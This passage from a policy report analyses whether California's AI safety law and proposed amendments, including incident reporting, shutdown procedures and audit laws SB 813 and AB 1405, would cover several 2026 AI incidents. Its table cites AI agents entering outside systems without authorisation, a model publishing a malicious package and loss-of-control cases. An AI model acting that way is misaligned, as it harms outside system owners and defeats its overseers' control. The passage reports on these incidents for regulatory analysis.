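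The ban on misleading statements might also apply. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. But the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably cover a preliminary account that the company published within a week and then corrected.

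### What the proposals would change

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, contrasts the governor's order of 18 September with his earlier veto of tougher rules. The Government Operations Agency produced the report required by the order, with help from Cal OES and four outside experts, and the governor released it on 18 November. It recommends that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and keep verified procedures for shutting models down.

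None of its main proposals would change the definition of catastrophic risk. Wider incident reporting would have the most direct effect on cases like those of 2026, but two plausible wordings give different results.

| Case | Act as it stands | Loss of control, with no injury required | Any unauthorised entry into an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
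| Mythos 5's malicious package | Not reportable | Disputed | Reportable |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not reportable | Disputed | Reportable |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | Not reportable | Disputed | Possibly not, because the worst attempts failed |

If legislators dropped the injury requirement, companies would still argue about whether a model that used an open connection was ever out of control. A rule about unauthorised entry would be easier to apply, but it would cover the British case only if it included attempts. Neither option would cover models below the computing threshold unless legislators changed the threshold too.

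The Legislature has adopted none of these recommendations, but Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditing that WilmerHale describes, and his September order told agencies to carry them out faster. According to Moses, the state has until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for the independent organisations that SB 813 will recognise. An audit by one of them will be relevant evidence if someone later sues the audited company, but it won't settle the case. AB 1405's register of auditors starts in 2029.

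The bills that Newsom announced on 1 December could move faster, but only if two-thirds of each house vote to make them urgent. Otherwise, a California law normally takes effect in the January after it passes, so a bill on incident reporting that passed in the spring of 2027 would apply from 1 January 2028.
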